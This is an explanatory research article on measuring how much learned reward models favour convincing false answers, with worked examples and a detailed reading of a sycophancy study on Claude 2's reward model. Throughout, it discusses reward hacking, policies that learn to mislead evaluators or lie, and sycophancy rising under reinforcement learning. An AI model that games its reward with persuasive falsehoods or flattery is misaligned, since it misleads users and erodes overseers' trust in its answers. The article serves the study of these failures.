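# Measuring how much learned reward models pay for convincing false answers

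## What does it mean for a reward model to pay for a false answer?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After initial training on a large body of text, it can continue a document but is not yet much use for answering questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of answers and fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score well with the reward model.

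Reward models are fitted to people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. The people choosing do not always know which answer is true, so the reward model may score a well-written falsehood above a plain truth. Training will then push the policy towards the falsehood. In this sense a reward model can pay for a false answer, and one can try to measure how much.

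### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a large set of pairs. Each pair holds one prompt and two answers to it, with a mark for the answer that a judge preferred. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength *p* and sets the chance that A beats B at *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, this becomes

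P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For each pair of answers, training minimises −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). This loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one. It rises to about 2.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 lower, and the update to the network is stronger.

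The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores on that prompt would not change the fit. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and it is risky to compare the scores of answers to different questions.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that one can fit the same model, with the same loss, to pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. Its scores should then track correctness. So whether a Bradley–Terry reward model favours true answers depends on who labelled the pairs and what they could check.

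### From scores to behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* answers from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so the whole effect comes from selection.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The algorithm samples answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. Left to itself this can drive the policy into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as

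maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy being trained and π_base the policy before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β weakens the penalty for drifting from π_base, so training pushes harder for a high score. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. Practical algorithms only approximate the objective's exact solution, in which the new probability of each answer is its old probability times e^(β*r*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

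Suppose the starting policy has only two answers to a question, a true one that it gives 90% of the time and a false one that it gives 10% of the time. If the reward model scores the false answer higher by 1, the exact solution raises that answer's share to about 45% with β = 2 and about 86% with β = 4. Best-of-16 sampling returns the false answer whenever it appears at least once in 16 draws, which happens about 81% of the time.

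Whether a small lead is harmless depends on the procedure. Under the penalised objective, a lead of 0.01 would hardly matter at these values of β. Under best-of-n, it would matter exactly as much as a lead of 1, because selection uses only the ranking.

### Correctness, human judgement and the learned score

Three different things are called reward, and it helps to distinguish them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), a study of human evaluators before and after RLHF, uses a separate symbol for each.

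Developers want correct answers to questions of fact. Confirming that an answer is correct requires a check that does not depend on the evaluator being tested, such as review by several experts with no time limit or a full set of unit tests for a program. Such checks usually cost too much to run on every answer in training.

In practice, developers can collect human judgements, typically from one person with a few minutes to spare. People in that position take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long, or sycophantic (endorsing what the user already believed).

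The learned score comes from a network trained to imitate human judgement, because even a hurried human is too slow and expensive to score answers during training. It inherits the weaknesses of the human judgements and may add errors where the network has fitted them badly. The learned score is the only one of the three that the policy is trained on. When a policy raises this score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure, researchers call it reward hacking.

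One answer to the question "Which planet has the hottest surface?" reads, "I think it's Venus." Another reads, "Mercury. It orbits closest to the Sun, receives the most intense sunlight of any planet, and its day side reaches about 430 °C." The Venus answer is right. The Mercury answer is wrong, but its supporting facts are all true, so a rater who spends a minute looking them up will confirm them. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters prefer the Mercury answer (an invented but plausible figure). A reward model that fits these choices well will score it about 0.85 higher than the Venus answer, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70. The reward model then favors the false answer, as most of the raters did, even though no one lied to them or sabotaged the data.

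When a reward favours false answers, what we can infer about the developers depends on where the reward came from. Shapira and colleagues contrast learned rewards with verifiable ones, where a proof checker or a set of tests decides the score. If a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly. With a learned reward, the fitting may have gone exactly as intended, and the reward favours wrong answers because the raters chose them.

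### The deception premium

The Venus example compares the false answer with a poorly written true one, "I think it's Venus." A better true answer would be, "Venus, at about 465 °C. Mercury is closer to the Sun but has almost no atmosphere, while the thick carbon dioxide on Venus traps heat." If 80 out of 100 raters prefer this to the Mercury answer, its score is about 1.39 higher. The same false answer can therefore score higher or lower than a true one, depending on which true answer it is compared with.

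A definition of the payment has to settle this, and the natural way is to give each side its best case. The deception premium on a question is the score of the best false answer minus the score of the best true answer:

premium(*x*) = max *r*(*x*, *y*) over false *y* − max *r*(*x*, *y*) over true *y*.

Any constant that the reward model adds to all answers on a prompt cancels out of the premium. A positive premium means some false answer outscores every true one, so a policy that maximises its score will end up saying something false. If the premium is negative, the best true answer outscores every false one. If the three planet answers were the only ones possible, the premium would be about −1.39, and the Mercury answer, though persuasive, would score below the best true answer.

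Because this quantity uses maxima, it differs from the average score of false answers minus the average score of true ones, and the two can have opposite signs. For example, most false answers may score badly while one scores very well. Nobody can score every possible answer, so researchers use the highest-scoring answers they have found, and they need to choose units and estimators carefully.

### The same idea in auction theory

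Economists have a well-developed theory of a closely related quantity, the gain from misreporting. In an auction, each bidder knows what an item is worth to her and reports a value, which may be false. A mechanism (the rules that turn reports into outcomes and payments) is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by misreporting. Many real mechanisms are not incentive compatible, so theorists also study how much a bidder can gain. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) uses a standard relaxation in which a mechanism is γ-incentive compatible if no bidder can gain more than γ by misreporting.

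Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100 and the highest rival bid is 60. If the winner pays her own bid, a truthful bid of 100 wins but gains her nothing, while a bid of 61 gains her 39. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, she pays 60 with either bid, and she can't do better by misreporting her value.

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) builds auctions out of neural networks. Like reward models, these networks don't guarantee that telling the truth gets the best result. The paper therefore defines a bidder's regret as the most utility she could gain by bidding untruthfully while the other bids stay fixed. The auction is incentive compatible if and only if every bidder's expected regret is zero. Regret becomes very nearly the deception premium if we replace utility with the reward model's score and untruthful bids with false answers.

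Regret and the premium differ in two ways that affect how to read a measurement. Regret cannot be negative, so it corresponds only to the positive part of the premium. Also, a bidder knows her own valuation and can always report it, whereas a policy may be unable to identify the hottest planet. If it cannot produce the good Venus answer, a confident guess may be its best option even where the premium is negative. The claim that a reward with no positive premium gives no incentive to answer falsely therefore applies only to a policy that can give the best true answer, and does not cover guesses made out of ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies the related question of when even verifiable rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments use small open models on a synthetic task, code and grade-school mathematics.

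Auction theorists also find it hard to search for a maximum in practice. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that when the search misses the most profitable misreport, the estimated regret can be well below the true regret. An incomplete search can make the deception premium look too small if it misses a false answer, or too large if it misses a true one. Balcan and colleagues prove, for several kinds of auction, that searching a finite grid of valuations comes close to the true maximum, but written answers do not lie on such a grid.

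Some researchers have tried to design rewards that remove the incentive to give false answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes a training reward based on peer prediction, a family of methods that score an answer by how well it helps to predict what others say. The paper proves that the reward is incentive compatible when all participants share the same prior beliefs, and extends the result to differing priors when the pool of participants is large and diverse. Ordinary reward models have no such proof, so how much they reward convincing false answers has to be measured by experiment.

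### A false answer need not be a lie

In the peer-prediction proof, participants are rewarded for reporting what they believe, which may be false. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system truthful when its statements describe the world correctly, and honest when they match its own beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. If the model faithfully reports a mistaken belief, the result is an inaccuracy rather than a lie.

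A test for lies therefore needs some way to tell what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Ren and colleagues ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare what it writes with that belief. They build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and do not check for it separately. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the levels may have changed, but the result still gives good reason not to infer either property from the other.

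Most studies of reward models check only whether an answer is false. This is enough to measure how much a reward model rewards false answers, because it scores the prompt and the answer without access to what the policy believes. Suppose one policy consistently names Mercury when asked in neutral terms, while another consistently names Venus but has learned that the Mercury answer scores well. If both give the Mercury answer in the same words, they get the same score. A positive premium therefore applies whether the policy is lying or mistaken, and the word "deception" in the premium's name implies nothing about intent.

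Even a reward that always favoured the truth in training would not guarantee an honest model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not about sunshine. Correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give the AI an incentive to report its beliefs. But an AI that instead predicts what the evaluators would judge to be true earns the same reward on every question they can check, and its answers may differ from an honest AI's only on sunshine. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

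## How is the payment measured, and in what units?

The deception premium is the difference between two maxima over all possible answers. Nobody can compute either maximum, so researchers report quantities that are easier to obtain. Four are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same reward model, sometimes even on whether it favours true or false answers.

### Four measures

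The simplest measure is the win rate of false answers. A researcher collects pairs, each with one true and one false answer to the same question, and counts how often the reward model scores the false answer higher. Benchmarks of reward models usually report pairwise accuracy, which is the complement, so an accuracy of 74% means a false-answer win rate of 26% (ignoring ties). A win rate has no units because it uses only the ranking of the two answers, so it treats a false answer that wins by 0.01 the same as one that wins by 3.

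The mean reward gap is the average score of the false answers minus the average score of the true ones, so it is negative when true answers score higher on average. It reflects the size of the score differences. However, it describes the typical false answer, whereas optimisation favours atypical ones.

A search looks directly for false answers that score unusually high. The researcher draws many answers from a policy, or trains a policy to produce high-scoring ones, checks which are true, and subtracts the highest score of a true answer from the highest score of a false one. This method comes closest to measuring the premium, but it takes the most work, and the result depends on how thoroughly the researcher searched.

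The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct. It suits human evaluators, who can judge an answer "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model outputs only a number, so the rate depends on a chosen cut-off. The scores on each prompt can shift by a constant without changing the model's fit to its training data, so the same cut-off may be strict on one question and lax on another. The rate also leaves out true answers, so an evaluator that accepts everything has a false-positive rate of 100% even though it gives a policy no reason to prefer false answers.

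### What a gap of 0.6 means

Suppose one reward model scores a false answer 0.6 below the true one, and a second scores it 3 below. We can't conclude from these raw numbers that the second is five times as strict.

The zero point causes the least trouble, because it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. For statisticians who need to fix a zero point, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which minimises the total variance of the estimates.

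The size of the unit is harder to settle. In theory, a Bradley–Terry score has a natural unit, since each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by *e*, about 2.72. A gap of −0.6 then predicts that judges will prefer the false answer in σ(−0.6), or about 35%, of comparisons, even though the reward model itself always ranks the true answer first.

The forecast win rates are accurate only if the reward model's gaps fit the judges' preferences. Widening the gap on a pair that the network already ranks correctly still lowers the training loss, so longer training can widen the gaps without any change in what the judges prefer. Reward models trained with a different loss may not have this unit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting probabilities from reward scores requires a calibration step. For pairs, a simple way to calibrate is to collect new human judgements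 and find the number *s* for which σ(gap/*s*) matches the observed win rates. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates human annotators with *s* = 0.5. On that scale, a gap of −0.6 means that the false answer wins 23% of comparisons.

One should also convert each gap to a win rate before averaging, because the order changes the result. For example, if two questions have gaps of +3 and −5, the mean gap is −1, which converts to a 27% win rate for the false answer. But the false answer wins about 95% of comparisons on the first question and under 1% on the second, an average of 48%.

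Another approach is to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged, so it at least lets us compare two reward models. But the standard deviation depends on which answers are in the pool. Adding gibberish to both sides increases the spread and makes the same preference for truth look weaker.

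*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reward models, includes a test that suggests a different unit. The test uses questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. The premium could be stated as a multiple of that second margin. A premium of 1 would mean that the highest-scoring false answer leads the highest-scoring true one by as much as the top-scoring correct colour leads the lowest-scoring one, though all correct colours ought to score the same.

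Under the penalised objective, how far training shifts the odds between two answers depends on β times their reward gap, so a gap of 0.5 at β = 4 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 2. A gap published without its β shows which answer training favours, but not how strongly.

### Two reward models that look alike

The measures can disagree even when their units are good. For example, two reward models, A and B, might score answers to one question. Under both models, scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for true answers and 0 for false answers. Under A, the standard deviation is 0.5 for true answers and 1.5 for false answers. Under B, it is about 1.12 for both.

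| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward gap | −1 | −1 |
| Cohen's *d* | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Win rate of false answers | 26% | 26% |
| False-positive rate, with a cut-off that accepts 90% of true answers | 41% | 65% |
| Expected best false score minus expected best true score, 4 draws of each | +0.03 | −1 |
| The same, 16 draws of each | +0.77 | −1 |

The win rates match because the difference between a random false score and a random true score has the same distribution in both cases, with mean −1 and variance 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5. The cases differ when we compare the best of several draws. The expected maximum of *n* normal draws is *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. Under A, the best false answer scores 1.5*m* on average and the best true answer scores 1 + 0.5*m*, so the false answer leads by *m* − 1. Under B, the two spreads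 are equal, so the best false answer trails by 1 on average for any number of draws.

Whether A or B has the lower false-positive rate depends on the cut-off. A's rate is lower in the table, but at a stricter cut-off of 2, A accepts about 9% of false answers and 2% of true ones, while B accepts about 4% of false answers and 19% of true ones.

The pattern in A is at least plausible for real answers, because false answers range from obvious nonsense to polished errors, while competent true answers tend to resemble each other. Under very light optimisation, the share of false answers changes in proportion to the covariance between falsehood and score, so the effect depends on the gap in mean score between the policy's own true and false answers. As optimisation gets heavier, the effect depends increasingly on the upper tail of scores, where A and B differ.

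### Why a search gives only a lower bound

A search examines only some of the possible answers, so the highest score it finds for a false answer is a lower bound on the highest score a false answer could get. Under reward model A, scores follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so this bound keeps rising with more draws. A thousand draws of each kind would put the best false answer ahead by about 2.24. A report of the largest gap found means little unless it gives the number of draws.

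The score of the best true answer found is also a lower bound, and subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound in either direction. A's expected lead is +1.13 with 16 false draws and 4 true ones, but −0.34 with 4 false draws and 16 true ones. A researcher who puts most of the search effort into finding convincing false answers can therefore produce a positive premium by searching too little for true ones. The measurement is safest when the researcher can list and score every acceptable true answer, because the lead the search finds is then a lower bound on the premium.

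### Does pairwise accuracy predict what optimisation does?

Most published evaluations of reward models report accuracy on pairs. If real reward models differ as A and B do, two with the same accuracy could train very different policies. Several groups have tested whether this happens.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied human evaluators) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each reward model took a turn as the "golden" reward, standing in for true quality, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies for it. This gave 90 pairings. For each pairing the team optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the golden reward, and then compared them on the golden scale:

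normalised drop ratio = (*J*_proxy − *J*_start) / (*J*_golden − *J*_start).

Here *J* is the average golden score of the policy trained on the proxy, the policy trained on the golden reward, or the starting policy. A ratio of 1 means that training on the proxy worked as well as training on the golden reward, and a negative ratio means that optimisation made the policy worse than it was at the start. All the terms are on the same scale, so the ratio has no units.

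The team used this ratio to estimate policy regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Accuracy correlated with regret at 0.75 for best-of-n and at 0.64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The paper calls the relationship weak. The squared correlations show that accuracy accounts for about 57% and 41% of the variance in regret, and reward models with similar accuracy had noticeably different regret. A standard measure of calibration error had a rank correlation with regret of only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

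The same paper predicts, for a simple case, how much of a gain in learned score is real at a given accuracy. It assumes that the learned score equals the golden score, with variance σ_r², plus independent normal noise with variance σ². The real fraction of any gain is then σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²). Under these assumptions, half of the apparent gain is real for a reward model with 75% accuracy, and about 90% is real for one with 90% accuracy. Some best-of-n results were outliers from the predicted curve, and in some pairings the golden score fell as selection became stronger, which such noise cannot explain. Reward model A also violates the assumption of independent normal noise, because its scores are spread three times as widely for false answers as for true ones.

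Studies with a wider range of reward models give mixed results. Malik and colleagues scored 113 of them on questions with one correct and three incorrect answers, and the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven tasks under best-of-16. But among the 17 reward models they used for PPO, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 generally produced similarly good policies. PPO worked much less well when the reward model and the policy started from different post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, or when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. With a mismatched starting point, even top scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement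 stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Accuracy thus seems useful for telling bad reward models from decent ones, but much less useful for choosing which decent one to train on. These correlations also bear only indirectly on truth, because Wen, Lou and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used a reward model as the ground truth. Strictly, they measured how one learned score degrades another.

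Shang and colleagues also offer a theory of why accuracy misleads. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise an answer's probability according to how far it scores above the policy's current average, weighted by how probable it already is. A false answer that outscores a true one therefore does little harm if both score below the average, or if the policy almost never produces it. A false answer can also do harm when it scores lower than the true one. In one of their simulations, the best answer scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all the others score −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more probable than the best one, training first concentrates on it and stalls there. They prove, assuming a simplified policy and exact gradients, that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the 0.8 answer is a common false belief, the premium on that question is −0.2, but training may still leave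 the policy asserting the falsehood.

They used this theory to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores a misranking when the wrong answers all score below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Weighting answers by their probability did not consistently help.

### Design choices that move the result

Part of the problem is how researchers build their pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs on mathematics problems, whose final answers can be checked. They first measured how badly selection by each of 14 reward models goes wrong. They drew 1,024 solutions per problem, tracked the reward model's score and the true accuracy of the selected solution as *n* grew, and divided the area between the two curves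 by the area under the accuracy curve. A result of 0 means that the score tracks true accuracy perfectly. They then checked how well each design's test, which takes less computation, predicts this result. The share of variance explained (*r*²) ranged from about 0.01 to 0.94. The following figures are for one of their two policies.

| True answers | False answers | *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a human | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
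| 1, written by a human | 1, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| 1, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| 1, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| 1, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| 1, human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| 3, from randomly chosen models | 3, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

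Each figure is imprecise because there are only 14 reward models, but the differences are too large for chance alone to explain. They are relevant to each choice a researcher has to make.

The choice of true answer for comparison matters a great deal. Replacing a human solution with GPT-4o's rewriting of it, and changing nothing else, raised *r*² from 0.25 to 0.82. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word pieces) and skipped steps that the writer had done mentally, while the machine-written ones averaged 407. A test with short true answers and long false ones partly measures how the reward model responds to length. The number of answers compared also matters. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on Malik and colleagues' test, which sets one true answer against three false ones, than on the older RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of that drop comes from harder questions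 and part from the format. Under reward model A, a single true answer scores 1 on average and the best of three false ones scores about 1.27, even though false answers lose 74% of individual pairs.

The false answers can come from a policy's own mistakes, from a model told to make mistakes, or from popular misconceptions. Malik and colleagues mix natural errors with subtle factual mistakes that they told a model to make. Planted errors are easy to produce, but a policy in training might never make them. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing with the policy's own answers. Among four sources, test answers from the policy's base model predicted regret best for PPO and worst for best-of-n. Kim and colleagues got the steadiest results by mixing answers from many models.

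The true/false labels need the most care when the measure is the maximum score among false answers. Suppose true answers score 1 on average and false ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5 out of 100 answers labelled false are really true. The mean of the "false" group rises only from 0 to 0.05. But the best of the 5 mislabelled answers has an expected score of about 1.58, against about 1.24 for the best of the 95 truly false answers, so the most convincing "false" answer will usually be a true one. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand because automatic extraction of final answers was unreliable. For factual questions, they kept an answer only when two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate. This removes many mislabelled answers, but probably also the most convincing false ones, because the two models are likely to disagree about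 them.

Whether to control for length and style depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether falsity itself earns reward should hold them fixed. A researcher measuring the premium should instead give the true answer the same freedom of style that a policy has, by letting an equally capable writer polish it for the same reward model.

### Rewriting an answer to change one thing

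To hold everything but truth fixed, one could ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only whether it is true. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) develops a general method of this kind for any attribute of a text. The paper starts from the problem that the plain mean gap can include the effects of other attributes. If negative film reviews in a data set also have more typos, the average difference in reward between positive and negative reviews includes the effect of typos, and collecting more data does not remove it.

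Rewriting once is also flawed, because the rewriter makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In one test, the team added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. One review that began with a vowel, and so had typos, scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the two would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

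The remedy is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o turned the clean consonant version back into one that began with a vowel, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing them gives an effect of zero, since both have corrected spelling. Across the data set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in means moved away from zero.

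On leading reward models, the plain gap gave much bigger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness. The team concludes that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. The experiments covered sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness. Both assumptions look harder to meet for truth. Falsifying an answer may take one changed name, while correcting it may require a new explanation and more words, so the side effects may not cancel. The rewriter must also be able to supply the right answer. And if an error lowers the score less when the tone is confident, the effects of tone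 and truth no longer add.

The direction of the rewrite can also change the estimate. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of removing an attribute from answers that have it from the effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. For truth, the first is the average change in reward from making true answers false, and the second is the average change from making false answers true. Because both are averages, even perfect rewriting would correct only the mean reward gap, and finding the maximum gap would still require a search.

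## How often is a convincing false answer scored above a true one?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) reported an early direct test from Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They compared persuasive false answers with true ones, scoring both with the reward model used to train Claude 2, the company's 2023 assistant. Anthropic had fitted that reward model to human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

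### The misconception study

The team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. About half came from a podcast that debunks health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. GPT-4 produced the rest, and one researcher checked them using web searches and GPT-4.

To grade difficulty, the team asked Claude 2 whether each claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then sorted the claims into eight levels, from least likely to be true (level 1) to most likely (level 8). Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so levels 1 to 6 differ by only fractions of a percentage point. Nearly all the claims it found at all plausible are in levels 7 and 8.

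In each test prompt, a user states a misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. The team prepared three kinds of reply. The bare correction was one of three short lines written by people, such as "I don't think that's right", whichever the reward model scored highest. The explained correction was a paragraph refuting the claim, written by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For the false answer, the team told the same version to deceive the reader subtly, generated 4,096 paragraphs, and kept the one scored highest by a related reward model, which had been used to train that version.

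The Claude 2 reward model scored the false answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

The false answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the true ones. For most misconceptions, the explained correction scored highest, the false paragraph came second and the one-line denial came last. The 95% figure therefore mostly reflects how much an explanation raises the score. A rater might well mark down a one-line denial for explaining nothing, even while knowing it was right. The deception premium was not necessarily positive on 95% of the questions, because a better true answer was available.

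The explained corrections were probably not the best true answers either. The paper describes a search only for the false answers, so it seems that a false paragraph picked from 4,096 was compared with a single ordinary true one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4,096 draws is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Only part of this advantage would carry over to the Claude 2 reward model, because the search used a different one. But even if the two models' scores correlated at only 0.5, the search would have raised the false answer's score by about 1.8 standard deviations. Choosing the true answer the same way would probably lower the 45%, perhaps by a lot. But the false answers could have scored even higher if the team had searched with the Claude 2 reward model itself.

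The 45% is also based on few items. Level 8 contains 33 misconceptions, so if "hardest" means that level alone, the false answer scored higher on about 15 of them. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 62%.

The grading method also tends to put doubtful labels in the hardest level. If a supposed misconception is true, Claude 2 should give it a high probability of being true, which places it at level 8. That level includes some claims that are at least partly defensible: that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". The researchers warn that some of their statements may be factual and recommend a larger, better-checked set for a definitive test. If 5 of the 33 claims were true, and the "false" answer won on all 5, it would have won on only 10 of the remaining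 28, or 36%.

### People judging the same pairs

The team also showed crowd-workers each prompt with the false answer and the explained correction, and asked them to choose the better reply. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgements. The team told them not to check facts with outside sources, to imitate a setting in which people must supervise answers on subjects they don't know well.

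People tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. Sharma and colleagues plot the rates by difficulty level, on an axis marked up to 40%, but do not tabulate them. Each level has only about 33 pairs, so small differences between neighbouring levels mean little. This test did not include the bare correction, so there is no human figure to compare with the reward model's 95%.

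The plot shows the average judgement and the majority vote among the five workers. Majority voting helps when most people would get a pair right. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of choosing the false answer, the majority chooses it about 16% of the time. But if the false answer is convincing enough to raise that chance to 60%, the majority chooses it about 68% of the time. Collecting more votes from the same kind of rater would therefore remove careless mistakes but reward the most convincing falsehoods more consistently.

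These workers were also not the users who had stated the misconception. They judged which of two arguments was more convincing, with nobody agreeing with or contradicting them. The researchers expected this to make the judgements more reliable, so the results may understate how often a user who held the belief would choose the answer that endorsed it.

### Selecting from thousands of answers

The team then tested how well the Claude 2 reward model selects from many answers. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 answers from the helpful-only model, again prompted to agree with the user, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. They used Claude 2 to judge whether that answer refuted the misconception. For comparison, they used an oracle, an idealised reward model that always picks a truthful answer if there is one.

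On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers the Claude 2 reward model selected were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the oracle. The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 answers refutes the misconception. So on about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one. That is about two-thirds of the hardest misconceptions for which a truthful answer was available.

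This looks much worse than the 45% in the paired test, although the reward model is the same. The difference is at least partly due to how many truthful and false answers there were to choose from. The policy was instructed to agree with the user, so truthful answers were probably rare and perhaps not very good. If 1% of the 4,096 answers were truthful, a reward model whose scores were unrelated to truth would select a truthful answer 1% of the time. One that did so 25% of the time would clearly favor truthful answers, but it would still select a false one 75% of the time because there would be about 4,050 false answers and only about 40 truthful ones.

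Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall. The selected answers were truthful more often than answers taken from this policy without selection, but selecting with the oracle increased truthfulness by much more.

The researchers also tested a variant of the same reward model. Before the conversation, they inserted a user request for an analysis of factual accuracy "without any regard for what I believe" and a reply in which the assistant agrees. This variant reduced sycophancy somewhat more than the ordinary reward model did, but less than the oracle did. The network was unchanged, so its ordinary scores did not make full use of its ability to tell true answers from false ones. Part of the reward for false answers seems to come from how the reward model interprets what the user wants.

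### Selection and training without instructions to deceive

In the experiments above, the policy was instructed to produce falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-n selection on ordinary prompts, with up to 32 answers per prompt, and measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is the change in how positively a model comments on an argument when the user claims to like or dislike it. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user suggests an answer. Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model repeats a user's misattribution of a famous poem without correcting it.

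Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. Selecting with the variant prompted to value truth gave less sycophantic answers on all three measures (feedback, answer and mimicry sycophancy). During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. In another model trained by reinforcement learning against a different, 52-billion-parameter reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

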